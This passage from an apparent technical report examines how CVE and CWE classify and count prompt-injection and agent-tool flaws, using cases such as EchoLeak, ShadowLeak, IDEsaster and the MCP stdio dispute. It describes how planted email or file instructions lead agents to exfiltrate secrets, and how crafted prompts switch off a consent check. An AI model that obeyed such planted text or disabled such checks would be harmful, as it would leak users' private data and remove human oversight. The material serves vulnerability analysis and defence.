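Ravia's own comparison is close to the confused deputy problem. Some Unix programs run with their owner's privileges, no matter who starts them. An ordinary user who tricks such a program into opening a protected file gains access he should not have. In EchoLeak, the email corresponds to the ordinary user and the language model to the privileged program. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and considers it the main warning sign in the attack.

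Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products. The attack is possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An email assistant needs the first two to do its job. A developer could have stopped the theft by removing any one of the three, so the flaw is hard to assign to a single type.

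In MITRE's CWE, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines a chain as a set of weaknesses that an attacker must be able to reach one after another to exploit a vulnerability. EchoLeak fits this definition well. Whether each weakness in the chain should get its own CVE ID is a separate question.

### Microsoft's choice of type

Microsoft described EchoLeak in its CVE record as "Ai command injection" and classified it as CWE-77. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft replaced this type with CWE-74 on 20 February 2026. That was still the only type in the record in November, according to GCVE (2025), and the NVD had not added one of its own.

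CWE-74 covers injection in general. It includes CWE-77, which in turn includes CWE-1427, the type MITRE wrote for language models, so Microsoft moved one step further from CWE-1427. That type was available when Microsoft published the record in June 2025. GitLab had used it four months earlier for the prompt injection that leaked private issues.

Microsoft may have had a good reason for the change, but the record does not include one. CWE-77 concerns commands, and in EchoLeak the attacker never ran a command on Microsoft's computers in the usual sense. CWE-74 also covers data structures and records, so it is less likely to be wrong, but it is less informative because it applies equally to an attack on a database.

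Even CWE-74 fits awkwardly. Its definition, as reproduced in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), describes software whose developer assumed that some input was data and some was control, but failed to check this assumption. Copilot's developers presumably did assume that an incoming email was data. But a language model gave them no reliable way to enforce that assumption, so better checking for special characters would not have been enough.

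MITRE considers this difficulty smaller than many AI researchers do. According to CWE, most weaknesses describe insecure behaviour, whether it results from design, code, configuration or data. On that view, an analyst can classify Copilot's behaviour as an injection without deciding whether the model has anything like a separate channel for commands. This is a reasonable way to group similar flaws, but it does little to help developers fix them.

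### The warning attached to CWE-1427

MITRE attaches mapping notes to CWE entries to help analysts choose between them. In the note for CWE-1427, which CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces, MITRE asks analysts to make sure that the flaw involves improper neutralisation during prompt generation. It lists three cases that might have a different root cause: jailbreaks, the accidental inclusion of sensitive information, and prompts that include third-party material the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection".

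The CWE entry most people would associate with prompt injection may therefore be wrong for indirect injections such as EchoLeak. MITRE does not name an alternative. Elsewhere in the same entry, it warns that products often retrieve material from outside sources such as Wikipedia, and that developers should consider any such source potentially malicious. An analyst could read this warning as including indirect injection, which makes the choice harder.

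One way to reconcile the two passages is to ask whether the product had a good reason to use the source. Suppose a payroll assistant should answer questions from company policies but also retrieves comments from a public forum. The mistake is trusting the forum, and CWE-349 describes it well. An assistant that summarises email has to read messages from strangers. If it puts their text in the part of the prompt reserved for the developer's instructions, the mistake is in how it builds the prompt, and CWE-1427 is appropriate.

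This test does not settle EchoLeak, because Copilot did several jobs. It needed the stranger's email to summarise the inbox, but probably not to answer a question about the company's leave policy. Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot should never have put external email directly alongside internal documents and the employee's question. If they are right, CWE-349 fits at least as well as CWE-1427. An analyst who thinks employees reasonably expect Copilot to search all their email at once might still prefer CWE-1427, or use both.

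### What CWE 4.20 and CWE 5.0 changed

MITRE released CWE 4.20 on 30 April 2026 with a new view intended to make AI-related weaknesses easier to find, but it added no new weaknesses. A view is a selection of existing entries for a particular audience, and this one contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue.

MITRE divided the view into two overlapping categories. The smaller one, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, has four members, of which CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 are the most relevant to assistants. The other two concern recognition systems that adversarial images or sounds can fool, and generative models whose settings produce too many errors. The larger category adds 13 general weaknesses that often appear in products with AI, including CWE-77, CWE-79 and CWE-918. Analysts cannot put the view or either category in a CVE record, so they have to choose one of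 the weaknesses.

The view includes types for bad input, bad output and excessive privileges, but it omits CWE-349, CWE-441 and CWE-501, the three that best describe text crossing a trust boundary. This gap is unfortunate because analysts who follow the mapping note for CWE-1427 must look for another type when a product has trusted the wrong source. They can still use the omitted types, since the view is only a guide to the catalogue, and MITRE expects to update the view often.

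CWE 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 16 new weaknesses, but the larger change was to the format of the catalogue. Three additions could help with AI flaws:

- A new relationship, "Overlaps", lets MITRE mark types that partly cover the same ground. It would suit CWE-1427 and CWE-349.

- New fields record the fine distinctions between weaknesses and the aspects on which an entry concentrates, such as a behaviour or a resource.

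- MITRE can now specify stages of AI development, such as training and prompting, when it explains how a weakness arises or how to detect it.

So far, these changes have done little to settle how to classify indirect prompt injection. In CIRCL's copy of CWE 5.0, the entry for CWE-1427 uses the AI stages and has revised examples, but its mapping note still names no alternative, and it lists only CWE-77 as a related weakness. MITRE also released a parallel version, CWE 4.21, for organisations whose tools cannot yet read the 5.0 format.

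### Flaws in how a product builds its prompt

CWE-1427 is most useful when the developer has put an outsider's text in the wrong part of the prompt. CIRCL lists a clear example in veans, a tool for the task manager Vikunja. The tool copied project titles and task descriptions word for word into instructions that a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code) treated as authoritative. Anyone who could edit the project could give the agent orders. The developer can reduce the risk by moving the text out of those instructions and labelling it as data, but the agent may still sometimes follow it.

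GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 is harder to assess because GitLab gave it only CWE-1427, the short description does not explain how the attack worked, and the two linked reports are not public. The ratings in the record that CIRCL reproduces indicate that the attack required an account and another person's participation. This suggests that the attacker planted text and waited for someone with access to the private issue to use the AI feature. If so, it was an indirect injection, and the mapping note's warning applies. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether GitLab's software treated untrusted text as trusted or built the prompt badly.

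The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source coding agent, is more informative. CVE-2026-123653 concerns a function that finds documents and loads them into the agent's memory. A linked advisory refers to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that a project's developers write for coding agents. The file is convenient in a user's own project, but a user who downloads a stranger's project also downloads the stranger's instructions.

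VulDB, the vulnerability database that assigned this ID, used both CWE-1427 and CWE-349. The combination makes sense because CWE-1427 describes the effect on the prompt, while CWE-349 suggests that the agent should not have given a downloaded file the same authority as the user's instructions. A developer who read both could consider asking the user to approve a new project's instruction file before the agent loads it. The record also names the faulty function and a fixed version, as the Django record does.

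### A consent check that the model could switch off

The case for another type of flaw is stronger in CVE-2026-78379. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a package of tools that developers can give to AI agents. One tool runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. Another runs several tools in a batch and passes arguments to each. According to the record, a crafted prompt could make the batch tool pass an argument that put the Python tool in non-interactive mode. The Python tool would then run the attacker's code without asking for consent.

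Amazon classified this flaw as CWE-1427, improper neutralisation of prompt input. The attack begins with that input, but the main mistake is in ordinary code. A consent check protects the user when the model makes a bad decision, so the model should not be able to turn it off. The mistake resembles the Django flaw, where outsiders could reach an internal argument that the developers had not meant them to control. CWE-862, missing authorisation, fits this mistake better because it covers products that do not check whether someone may perform an action.

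The package did contain a check, as Amazon could point out, and a model that ignored the crafted prompt would never have bypassed it. But the user's protection then depends on the model. If the batch tool blocked that argument, the bypass would fail even when the model followed the attacker's instructions.

Two other flaws also let an attacker use the model to change a setting that a person should have controlled. Amazon published the first, CVE-2026-115415, in October 2026. It was in the same package, and a crafted prompt turned off the masking of passwords and other secrets. The second, listed by GCVE, was in MoviePilot, a media-management program whose AI model could mark a dangerous command as already confirmed. The CNA VulnCheck titled that record "Command Injection" but classified it as CWE-1427.

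### A chatbot whose answers ran as code

Lenovo's customer-support chatbot, Lena, had an unsafe rendering flaw in 2025. Researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, got Lena to write an answer in HTML. The support site displayed the answer as live content, and code in it sent the researchers the browser's session cookies, which keep a user logged in. When a human support agent opened the conversation, the code ran in the agent's browser too.

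CWE-79 describes this flaw well, so an analyst hardly needs an AI-specific type. The danger would have been similar if a customer had typed the code into the chat window and the site had displayed it in the same way. Lenovo could have prevented this attack, whatever the model wrote, by displaying the chatbot's answers as plain text or removing active content from them.

Prompt injection can also leak data without unsafe rendering. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit an attacker-controlled web address with that data included in it. The agent made the request from the service's servers, so the user's browser did not have to display anything. Safer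 rendering would have stopped the attack on Lena and blocked the route that EchoLeak used, but it would not have helped against ShadowLeak.

### What a wrong type costs

The most direct consequence is a wrong or incomplete repair. Each CWE entry includes ways to prevent the weakness it describes. For CWE-1427, MITRE recommends cleaning user input, separating it from the developer's instructions, training the model to ignore malicious text and monitoring the output. A developer could follow all this advice and still let an agent turn off its own consent check. Attacks would succeed less often, but a successful one could still turn off the check.

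Amazon's records are not unusual in this respect. Of the ten records that CIRCL listed first under CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026, four had only that type, even though their descriptions identified a missing or removable safeguard outside the prompt. Two were for the Strands flaws, and the others were for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, AI agents that let the model run commands on a computer without a list of permitted commands or a person's approval. CNAs seem to use CWE-1427 for almost any flaw that is exploited by starting with a hostile prompt, so the label describes the attack better than the weakness.

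Ravia makes a related case for more precise names. Security researchers once called many memory errors "buffer overflows". The narrower name "stack overflow" identified a group of these errors that developers could block in most circumstances by placing a known value in memory and checking whether an attack had overwritten it. Ravia thinks "LLM Scope Violation" could similarly lead to defences that detect when a stranger's text refers to private data. Aim Labs developed products based on this idea, so it had a commercial interest in the new term, but the comparison is sound because a name helps if developers can build a particular defence around it.

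Assigning a vulnerability the wrong type also distorts statistics. MITRE calculates its annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from how common each type is and how severe its vulnerabilities are on average. CWE acknowledges that the list depends on the quality of the types in CVE records, and that analysts often choose types that are too broad. EchoLeak, probably the best-known prompt injection with a CVE ID, now counts towards injection in general, so a search for CWE-1427 will not find it. GCVE (2025) also lists CVE-2025-59252, a flaw in Microsoft's Word Copilot, under CWE-77.

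Errors in the other direction are possible too. Johnson Controls used CWE-1427 for CVE-2026-106020, a flaw in an installer for building-control software. But the record describes search-order hijacking, in which an attacker places a malicious file where a program looks first, so that the program loads it. This has no obvious connection with language models. The company may have meant CWE-427, which covers this kind of flaw and differs by one digit.

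One mistaken record matters when the total is so small. In mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 records under CWE-1427. That appears to be a running total and not a page limit, since the page displayed only ten records and GCVE's version of the list had shown a total of 19 a month earlier. The NVD's total may differ. Even if 29 is a complete count of records under CWE-1427, it is a poor measure of how often prompt injection occurs, because it leaves out EchoLeak and probably includes an installer with no language model. A better count would require someone to read the descriptions as well as the CWE numbers.

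## How many vulnerabilities does one attack contain, and in whose product?

An attack can exploit several faults that CVE counts as one vulnerability. The main test is whether developers can fix the faults separately. When several products have the same problem, the count also depends on whether they share faulty code, or whether each could have used a shared component securely. That last question is hard to answer for AI assistants, because researchers have not settled how securely anyone can use a language model that reads untrusted text.

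### The counting rules

The CVE Program has some rules for several faults in one product and others for one fault that affects several products.

| Situation | CVE IDs | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can fix two vulnerabilities independently | One each | 4.2.11 | Should |
| The CNA is unsure whether they can | One | 4.2.12 | Should |
| Two vulnerabilities depend on each other completely | One | 4.2.15 | Must |
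| Several products share the vulnerable code | One | 4.2.13 | Must |
| They don't share it, or the CNA is unsure | One each | 4.2.13 | Should |
| Products use another product's functionality or specification insecurely, but a secure way exists | One each | 4.2.14 | Must |
| No secure way exists | One | 4.2.14 | Must |
| The CNA is unsure whether a secure way exists | One each | 4.2.14 | Should |

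Under rule 4.1.9, CNAs should consider whether vulnerabilities are "Independently Fixable" when deciding whether to separate them. In ordinary use, that means developers can fix one without fixing the other. The CVE Program expects CNAs to use judgement in interpreting the phrase.

Rule 4.1.10 covers conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination, such as an integer overflow and a buffer overflow. In an integer overflow, a number becomes too large for the space allotted to it and may wrap round to a small value. The program might then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it, which is a buffer overflow. If the buffer overflow happens only when the integer overflow does, a CNA should count one vulnerability.

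Two chat products that include the same faulty library for displaying images share the vulnerable code, so they share one CVE ID. Programs can also share functionality without sharing code. Suppose a standard for compressed files allows a tiny file to expand until it fills a disk. Programs can follow the standard securely by setting a size limit, so each program without a limit gets its own ID. But if a standard required every program to send passwords unencrypted, no program could follow it securely, and one ID would cover them all.

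A CNA should assign one ID if it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently, but separate IDs if it is unsure whether two products share the same underlying cause. The rules don't explain this difference, but it is sensible. Customers who install one update for two faults lose little if the faults share an ID, while customers of a second product may never notice a record written about the first.

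### One theft, three faults

Suppose that one vendor makes the whole of an office assistant, and that the theft of a password-reset code from an employee's mailbox depends on three faults:

1. The model obeys an instruction in a stranger's email to find the code.

2. The search tool has no permission check, so it searches the mailbox without establishing that the employee wanted this.

3. The chat window loads an image from an address that contains the code, which sends the code to the attacker.

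The vendor could stop this theft by repairing any one of them.

The case for a single ID is that the attacker gets the code only if all three faults are present. CVE's definition allows one vulnerability to contain several weaknesses, and the customer probably sees one problem. Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs to vulnerabilities, not to fixes, so three possible fixes do not prove that there are three vulnerabilities.

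The case for three IDs is that the vendor can train the model to resist the instruction, add a check to the tool or block outside images, and none of these repairs requires the others. The comparison with the memory errors is also weak. The buffer overflow happens only because of the integer overflow, but the chat window will load an outside image no matter how the address got into the answer.

The number of IDs can affect what the vendor repairs. With a single ID, the vendor might block images and mark the record as fixed while the tool still searches the mailbox on strangers' instructions. Another attacker could then have the assistant put the code in a calendar invitation. If the tool had its own ID, that record would still list no fix.

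Two IDs may be the best answer, because each fault needs its own fix. If the vendor repairs only the chat window, an attacker can still misuse the tool. If it repairs only the tool, an attacker can still use an image to leak whatever is already in the prompt. Both attacks also depend on the model's obedience, but without the tool or the image, that obedience would let the stranger do little more than distort a summary. A third ID would be easier to justify in products where a distorted summary might harm integrity.

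Another CNA could reasonably disagree. A CNA that remains unsure should assign a single ID, which it can split later. If it has already assigned several IDs, it can merge them and reject those that become redundant. Rule 4.1.14 recommends that CNAs explain complicated decisions where useful, for example in the record's description.

Microsoft assigned one CVE ID to all five stages of EchoLeak. It ran the services involved and fixed them itself, so customers had no separate updates to track. A single ID would be a bigger problem for customers if they had to install each fix themselves.

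### When three companies supply the parts

Often, different companies make the model, the tool and the application. A single ID is then harder to defend, because the faults are in separate products with separate code. Each company can also prevent different things:

- The model maker can train the model to resist planted instructions, but it may not know which tools its customers will connect.

- The tool maker can check permissions in ordinary code, whatever the model requests. But if every request arrives with the employee's login, the tool maker cannot tell whether the idea came from her or from an email.

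- The application maker decides which text enters the prompt, which tools the model can use and how to display the answer.

Fixing the missing permission check may therefore require work from two companies. The application would have to flag to the tool that a request followed from a stranger's email, and the tool would have to reject it. Since neither change would help without the other, one CVE ID could be right even though both companies have to act.

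When a vendor that is a CNA learns of a vulnerability in a component it uses, rule 4.2.16.6 requires it to notify the component's supplier. If that supplier is also a CNA, it gets the first chance to assign the ID. Suppose the application maker traces the theft to a faulty permission check in a library. The library's maker assigns an ID and releases a fix, which the application maker installs. Under rule 4.1.11, the application maker cannot treat that update as a new vulnerability, and its advisory should cite the library's ID.

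This works well when the component has a definite defect. But with a prompt injection, the model maker and the application maker may each reasonably blame the other.

### Can anyone use a language model securely?

Rule 4.2.14 is the closest the CVE Program comes to settling that argument. It applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality of another product. An assistant uses a model's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a CNA has to decide whether developers can use that ability securely. The answer depends on the product:

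- An email sorter uses a model to choose one of five folders, and ordinary code rejects any other output. A hostile email may end up in the wrong folder, but it cannot make the sorter send out files.

- A summariser has no tools and displays only plain text. A stranger can distort the summary but cannot use it to send data out.

- An office assistant reads all incoming email, searches private files and sends replies without approval, so its security depends on the model resisting every hostile email.

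The rule does not specify how much functionality a secure way has to preserve, so CNAs could disagree about the email sorter. One could conclude from it that a secure way exists, so each product without adequate limits must get its own ID. Another could reply that a limited assistant is a different product from the one customers bought, so no secure way exists and a single ID must cover all such assistants.

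It is also unclear what the single ID would identify. Assistants use models from different companies, with different weights. A CNA might assign one ID to each model, or treat instruction-following as functionality they all share. Either kind of record would be hard to use, because it could cover both a carefully limited product and one that sends out files at a stranger's request.

Researchers may take years to establish how far developers can secure the office assistant. A CNA doesn't have to wait for them, because under rule 4.2.14 it should give each vulnerable product its own ID if it is uncertain. The number of IDs therefore depends partly on what the CNA believes about the research, so one CNA could assign a single ID to the same fifty assistants for which another assigns fifty.

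The companies also have a stake in whether there is a secure way to use the model. If there is, the application makers receive the IDs and the model maker may receive none. Otherwise, the ID shifts from the applications towards the model. Separate IDs are still the better default, because they let customers see which products lack the necessary limits.

### IDEsaster and its 24 CVE IDs

The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30 Flaws in AI* (2025) describes more than 30 flaws that the security researcher Ari Marzouk found in AI coding tools over six months. He named the flaws IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which developers write, run and test code. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. By December 2025, 24 of the flaws had received CVE IDs.

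Marzouk tried the same general pattern on different products, combining a prompt injection with legitimate editor features to steal data or run code. Several of his attack chains worked on every AI IDE he tested.

Suppose an editor automatically opens a web address named in a project file to check the file's format. This is convenient when a developer writes the file. But a stranger could hide instructions in a project that the developer downloads. The AI agent reads them, finds a password and writes it into the address. The editor then opens the address, just as it would have before the agent was added, and sends the password to the stranger's server.

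Marzouk argued that the makers of these tools left the underlying editor out of their threat models (their accounts of what an attacker might use). In his view, they considered the new agent but assumed that long-established features were safe. Resilient Cyber, a podcast that interviewed him, also traces the flaws to the base editor that several tools share.

Taken literally, this could support one ID for each shared editor under rule 4.2.13, but separate IDs under rule 4.2.14 fit better. Cursor and Windsurf, for instance, are both based on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, while Zed is a separate editor. A shared ID requires the editor's own code to be vulnerable. In the example, the editor became dangerous only when a company gave an AI agent the power to change the file without asking, and another company could use the same editor securely by requiring approval. The case for a shared ID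 would be stronger if the editor's maker could add one check that protected every tool built on it.

One chain can produce a separate ID in each product, so the 24 IDs don't represent 24 unrelated mistakes. The totals also don't show that vendors rejected the remaining flaws. Some may have been awaiting an ID, and a CNA may have used one ID for several flaws that developers had to fix together.

### The dispute over command execution in MCP

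Cursor was also involved in a 2026 dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools. The application contains a client, and a program called a server provides the tool. MCP's local transport, stdio, lets the client start a server on the same computer and exchange messages with it through the server's standard input and output.

The client starts the server by running a command. An outsider who can change that command can run any program with the client's privileges. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, many products allowed this. Some had web pages where anyone could enter a server's settings without logging in. The product passed those settings to Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), a library for building MCP software, and the SDK ran the command they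 contained.

OX Security's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. They also got a harmless test entry into nine of 11 online directories of MCP servers. A developer who installed a malicious server from such a directory would run the attacker's code.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* attributes four kinds of exploit to a single root cause in Anthropic's SDK. OX Security recommended that the SDK run only commands from an approved list or from a fixed manifest, a file that declares in advance what may run. According to OX Security, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said developers were responsible for sanitising input.

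The two companies' positions lead to different counts. If the SDK's code is vulnerable, products that share it must share an ID under rule 4.2.13. If the SDK merely provides a powerful function that developers can use securely, each product that misuses it must get its own ID under rule 4.2.14.

CNAs assigned separate IDs. OX Security lists ten products but only nine different IDs, because CVE-2026-33224 appears beside both Bisheng and Jaaz. The list shows a patch for Bisheng but none for Jaaz, so the repeated number may be a clerical error. The separate IDs fit Anthropic's position better than OX Security's claim of a single root cause.

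There is good evidence that stdio can be used securely. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says stdio is not inherently vulnerable, although it warns of a serious risk when a separate proxy starts the servers. It also requires a client that offers one-click setup of a local server to show the user the exact command, label it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval. The protocol's maintainers have an interest in defending their design, but the technical point doesn't depend on trusting them, because if a developer fixes the command in advance, an outsider cannot change it by filling in a web form.

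OX Security's findings also suggest that its proposed repair would be incomplete. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands. The researchers got around it by passing arguments to npm and npx, which can download and run other software. An approved command could also start a malicious server from an online directory. OX Security sells products that detect unsafe MCP settings, so it has a commercial interest too.

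Still, a safer default in the SDK could block some of the simplest attacks in many products at once. A CNA might give the SDK its own ID for an insecure default under rule 4.1.3, though the published warnings weaken that case. The applications' IDs do not determine whether Anthropic should have made the mistake harder to commit.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy distinguishes defects in the specification from bugs in an SDK. It also excludes reports whose only harm is that a local client or server can crash or overload the other. That exclusion does not rule out OX Security's complaint, which concerns an outsider who chooses the command.

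Other vendors also placed the responsibility elsewhere. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes several of their replies:

- LangChain, which makes a framework for AI applications, assigned responsibility for checking untrusted input to the application's author.

- FastMCP, a library for building MCP software, did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability because the specification tells clients to start a local program.

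- Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool, treated it as a known issue with no CVE ID and no fix planned soon.

- Cursor called it intended behaviour because the user must accept a change to the settings file.

Each of these answers is reasonable by itself, but together they can leave the user as the only person expected to stop the attack.

Cursor's argument identifies a real difference between products. OX Security considered Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but Windsurf was the only one in which an attacker could run a command without user action. It is also the only one of the five with an ID in OX Security's list, CVE-2026-30615. A CNA could reasonably treat the missing approval step as Windsurf's own vulnerability, since the same transport can work with one in the other tools. However, an approval step gives little protection if the user cannot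 see or understand the command.

The separate IDs were useful when the vendors responded at different speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reported patches for LiteLLM and Bisheng but still listed Windsurf's flaw as "reported". A company that used LiteLLM and Windsurf could update the first and restrict the second without waiting for anyone to settle the argument about MCP.

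## Who assigns an identifier when the service is hosted or the vendor disagrees?

A vendor that is a CNA gets the first chance to assign an ID for a flaw in its own product, even if the product runs only on its servers. If the vendor declines, another CNA can assign the ID, though sometimes only after a dispute. When a hosted AI assistant has a flaw, the vendor usually fixes it and customers install nothing, so the vendor may see little reason to publish a record. The CVE rules recommend an ID in many of these cases but don't require one, and vendors have adopted different policies.

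### The right of first refusal

Suppose a researcher finds that a hosted office assistant sends out private files when it reads a hostile email. Under rule 4.2.1, she must first contact the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is usually the assistant's vendor. If the vendor doesn't assign an ID, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

| Is the flaw public? | Vendor's response | Next step | Time limit |
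|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Refuses, either in advance or within 72 hours, or does not respond within 72 hours | A Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the ID | 72 hours after the Root learns of the first refusal |
| No | Decides that there is no vulnerability | The researcher must use the dispute process | None in this rule |
| No | Agrees that there is a vulnerability but won't assign an ID | The researcher can assign one if she is a CNA with appropriate scope, or ask a CNA of last resort | None in this rule |

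A Root is an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. A CNA of last resort assigns IDs for flaws that would otherwise go without one, and MITRE runs one. In August 2026, the CVE Program added the shortcut shown in the last row so that people who agree about the vulnerability no longer need a formal dispute over who assigns the ID.

If the flaw is public and the vendor never replies, the researcher could have an ID within six days, provided that the Root hears of the silence as soon as the first 72 hours end. An unpublished report has no such deadline, although CNAs must answer requests "in a timely manner". The researcher could speed up the process by publishing, but this would put users at risk until the flaw is fixed. The choice is easier with a hosted service because no customer is left running an old version once the vendor has repaired its servers. She can then publish safely and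 ask for an ID.

A vendor can also lose its right of first refusal because of the terms it sets for security reports. Some companies accept reports only from people who agree to keep them confidential. Rule 3.2.4.2, also new in August, says a CNA must offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict the work needed to assign it and publish the record. If it doesn't, the researcher can go to another CNA.

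### Disputes with a vendor

Anyone can dispute a CNA's decision. The CNA should first try to settle the matter with the people involved, and after that everyone must follow the CVE Program's formal dispute policy. The program's Board discussed one case in which a second CNA went to MITRE on a researcher's behalf about how a vendor had handled a report.

If the dispute is valid, MITRE can assign an ID for a product in another CNA's scope. It does this only within its own part of the program, since CISA oversees a separate group of CNAs. MITRE says these disputes are common with vendors that use a "bug bar", a level of risk below which they assign no ID.

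A researcher who wins a dispute may still have to wait, because MITRE puts her request in the same queue as all its others. This is hard to reconcile with the 72-hour limit for public flaws. Her record may also contain less information than one from the vendor. MITRE tries to cover as many vulnerabilities as it can, and often leaves out the severity score and weakness type because an outsider needs a lot of time to work them out. An outsider would have even less information about a contested prompt injection in a hosted assistant, because it cannot inspect the code or the model.

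The vendor can dispute the published record. If its objection leads to a "disputed" tag, the record must include an explanation, and other members of the program must display both the tag and the explanation. Customers can then at least see that the vendor and the researcher disagree.

### When should a hosted flaw get an ID?

Rule 4.2.2 gives CNAs two recommendations. The first is that when a flaw is public or soon will be, a CNA should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and the product is within its scope. This applies even if customers have nothing to install, so the researcher's plan to publish her report on the office assistant would be enough.

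The second recommendation matters most when the vendor could keep the flaw quiet, for instance because its own staff found it. A CNA should disclose the flaw and assign an ID on either of two grounds: the vulnerability could cause significant harm, or someone other than the CNA or supplier needs to act or assess the risk. Three hypothetical flaws in the office assistant show how these grounds differ:

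- A stranger could take any file that the employee could open. The vendor repairs its servers overnight and customers have nothing to install, but the potential harm is significant, so the first ground applies.

- A stranger could plant false instructions in the assistant's saved notes, and they stay there after the repair. The second ground applies even if the likely harm is modest, because customers have to delete the notes.

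- A stranger could learn the title of the employee's next meeting. The harm is usually slight and the repair is complete, so neither ground clearly applies.

CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available. A vendor that has repaired its servers might object that the file theft no longer has the potential to cause harm, but the same argument would apply to any flaw with a patch.

The reference to risk assessment is harder to interpret. A law firm that used the assistant would want to know whether a stranger had taken its clients' files before the repair. Finding out looks like a risk assessment by someone other than the supplier. The vendor could reply that it has searched its logs and found no sign of an attack, so its customers have nothing left to assess. The strength of that reply depends on how complete the logs are, which the law firm cannot check.

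Both parts of rule 4.2.2 use "should", so a vendor that fixes a serious flaw and never mentions it doesn't break a binding rule. The vendor cannot assign an ID and keep it private, because CNAs must reject an ID if nobody discloses the vulnerability. It also cannot refuse an ID solely because the product is a cloud service, since rule 4.2.3 covers cloud products as well as AI.

### Microsoft and Google number some hosted flaws

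Until 2024, cloud providers rarely disclosed flaws they had already fixed for everyone. A 2019 change to the CVE rules allowed cloud vulnerabilities to receive CVE IDs if customers or peers had to act to resolve them, according to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022). Microsoft then assigned IDs when it had a specific message for customers.

In June 2024, Microsoft changed its policy and promised CVE IDs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to act (*Toward greater transparency*, 2024). It cited the "or" between the two grounds in rule 4.2.2.2 and encouraged other CNAs to consider what the rule meant for their products.

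Microsoft followed the newer approach with EchoLeak, assigning it a CVE ID even though customers had nothing to install. A vendor can therefore give a prompt injection in a hosted assistant a CVE record without waiting for the CVE program's AI playbook.

Customers learn little from some of these notices. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes the same message for each of four cloud vulnerabilities in May 2025: Microsoft had fully mitigated the vulnerability and users did not need to do anything.

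Google Cloud similarly promised in 2024 to assign CVE IDs to critical flaws even if users did not need to install a patch, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. It was still doing so in 2026, when an entry in its *Security bulletins* listed CVE-2026-14934, a critical flaw through which an attacker could take over another customer's code repository in BigQuery and two related products. Google had already applied the mitigations, and customers did not need to do anything.

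Google has been less consistent about flaws just below that level. Google Cloud assigned CVE-2026-4644 to a flaw in Integration Connectors that it rated "high" and that Google itself had repaired. But a September 2025 entry in Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* gives the same rating and no CVE ID to several flaws in Looker Studio, a tool for data reports. The flaws affected features including Conversational Analytics, which lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary language. An outside researcher had reported them through Google's bug bounty scheme, so acceptance under such a scheme doesn't guarantee an ID.

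Google also assigns identifiers to conventional flaws in hosted AI products. vuln.today's public listing *Google Cloud* describes a flaw, scored 9.3, in Vertex AI Search for Commerce. The service stored customers' imported data in locations with predictable names, so another customer could find and change it. An analyst can classify and explain this flaw without referring to the model's behavior.

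Both companies use the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag to tell customers that they don't need to do anything. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41105* (2026) shows the tag on a Microsoft record for a flaw in Azure Monitor. But under the CVE Program's rules, the tag means only that all the known products in the record exist solely as hosted services. Customers of such a service might still have to change a password or delete the assistant's saved notes. A security team that hides every record with this tag could miss those steps, so filtering on Microsoft's separate field for customer action is safer.

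### OpenAI generally does not

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and services. In its assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign IDs for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not reserve them for server-side issues. The policy applies to reports from outside the company. To get an ID, a flaw must also be exploitable and important.

OpenAI's policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report these through other channels. It doesn't mention indirect prompt injection. An email that made ChatGPT send out a user's private messages would compromise confidentiality, so it seems to fall within the policy's scope. But OpenAI could also classify the report as a safety issue, on the grounds that following the email's instructions is model behaviour. Even if OpenAI accepted the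 report as a security vulnerability, it would probably not assign an ID to a flaw it could fix on its own servers.

ShadowLeak, the email attack on ChatGPT's research agent, was a flaw of this kind, and it affected the user much as EchoLeak did. Under the two companies' policies, Microsoft would assign an ID if it considered such a flaw critical, and OpenAI generally would not.

This policy is hard to reconcile with the CVE rules. Rule 4.2.2 only recommends assigning an ID, so OpenAI can decline, but rule 4.2.3 forbids declining solely because the flaw is in the cloud. The policy doesn't necessarily break that rule, because its word "generally" allows exceptions. The policy might also count as advance notice that OpenAI won't assign an ID. If so, a researcher who has published a server-side flaw could ask a Root to decide without waiting 72 hours for OpenAI to answer.

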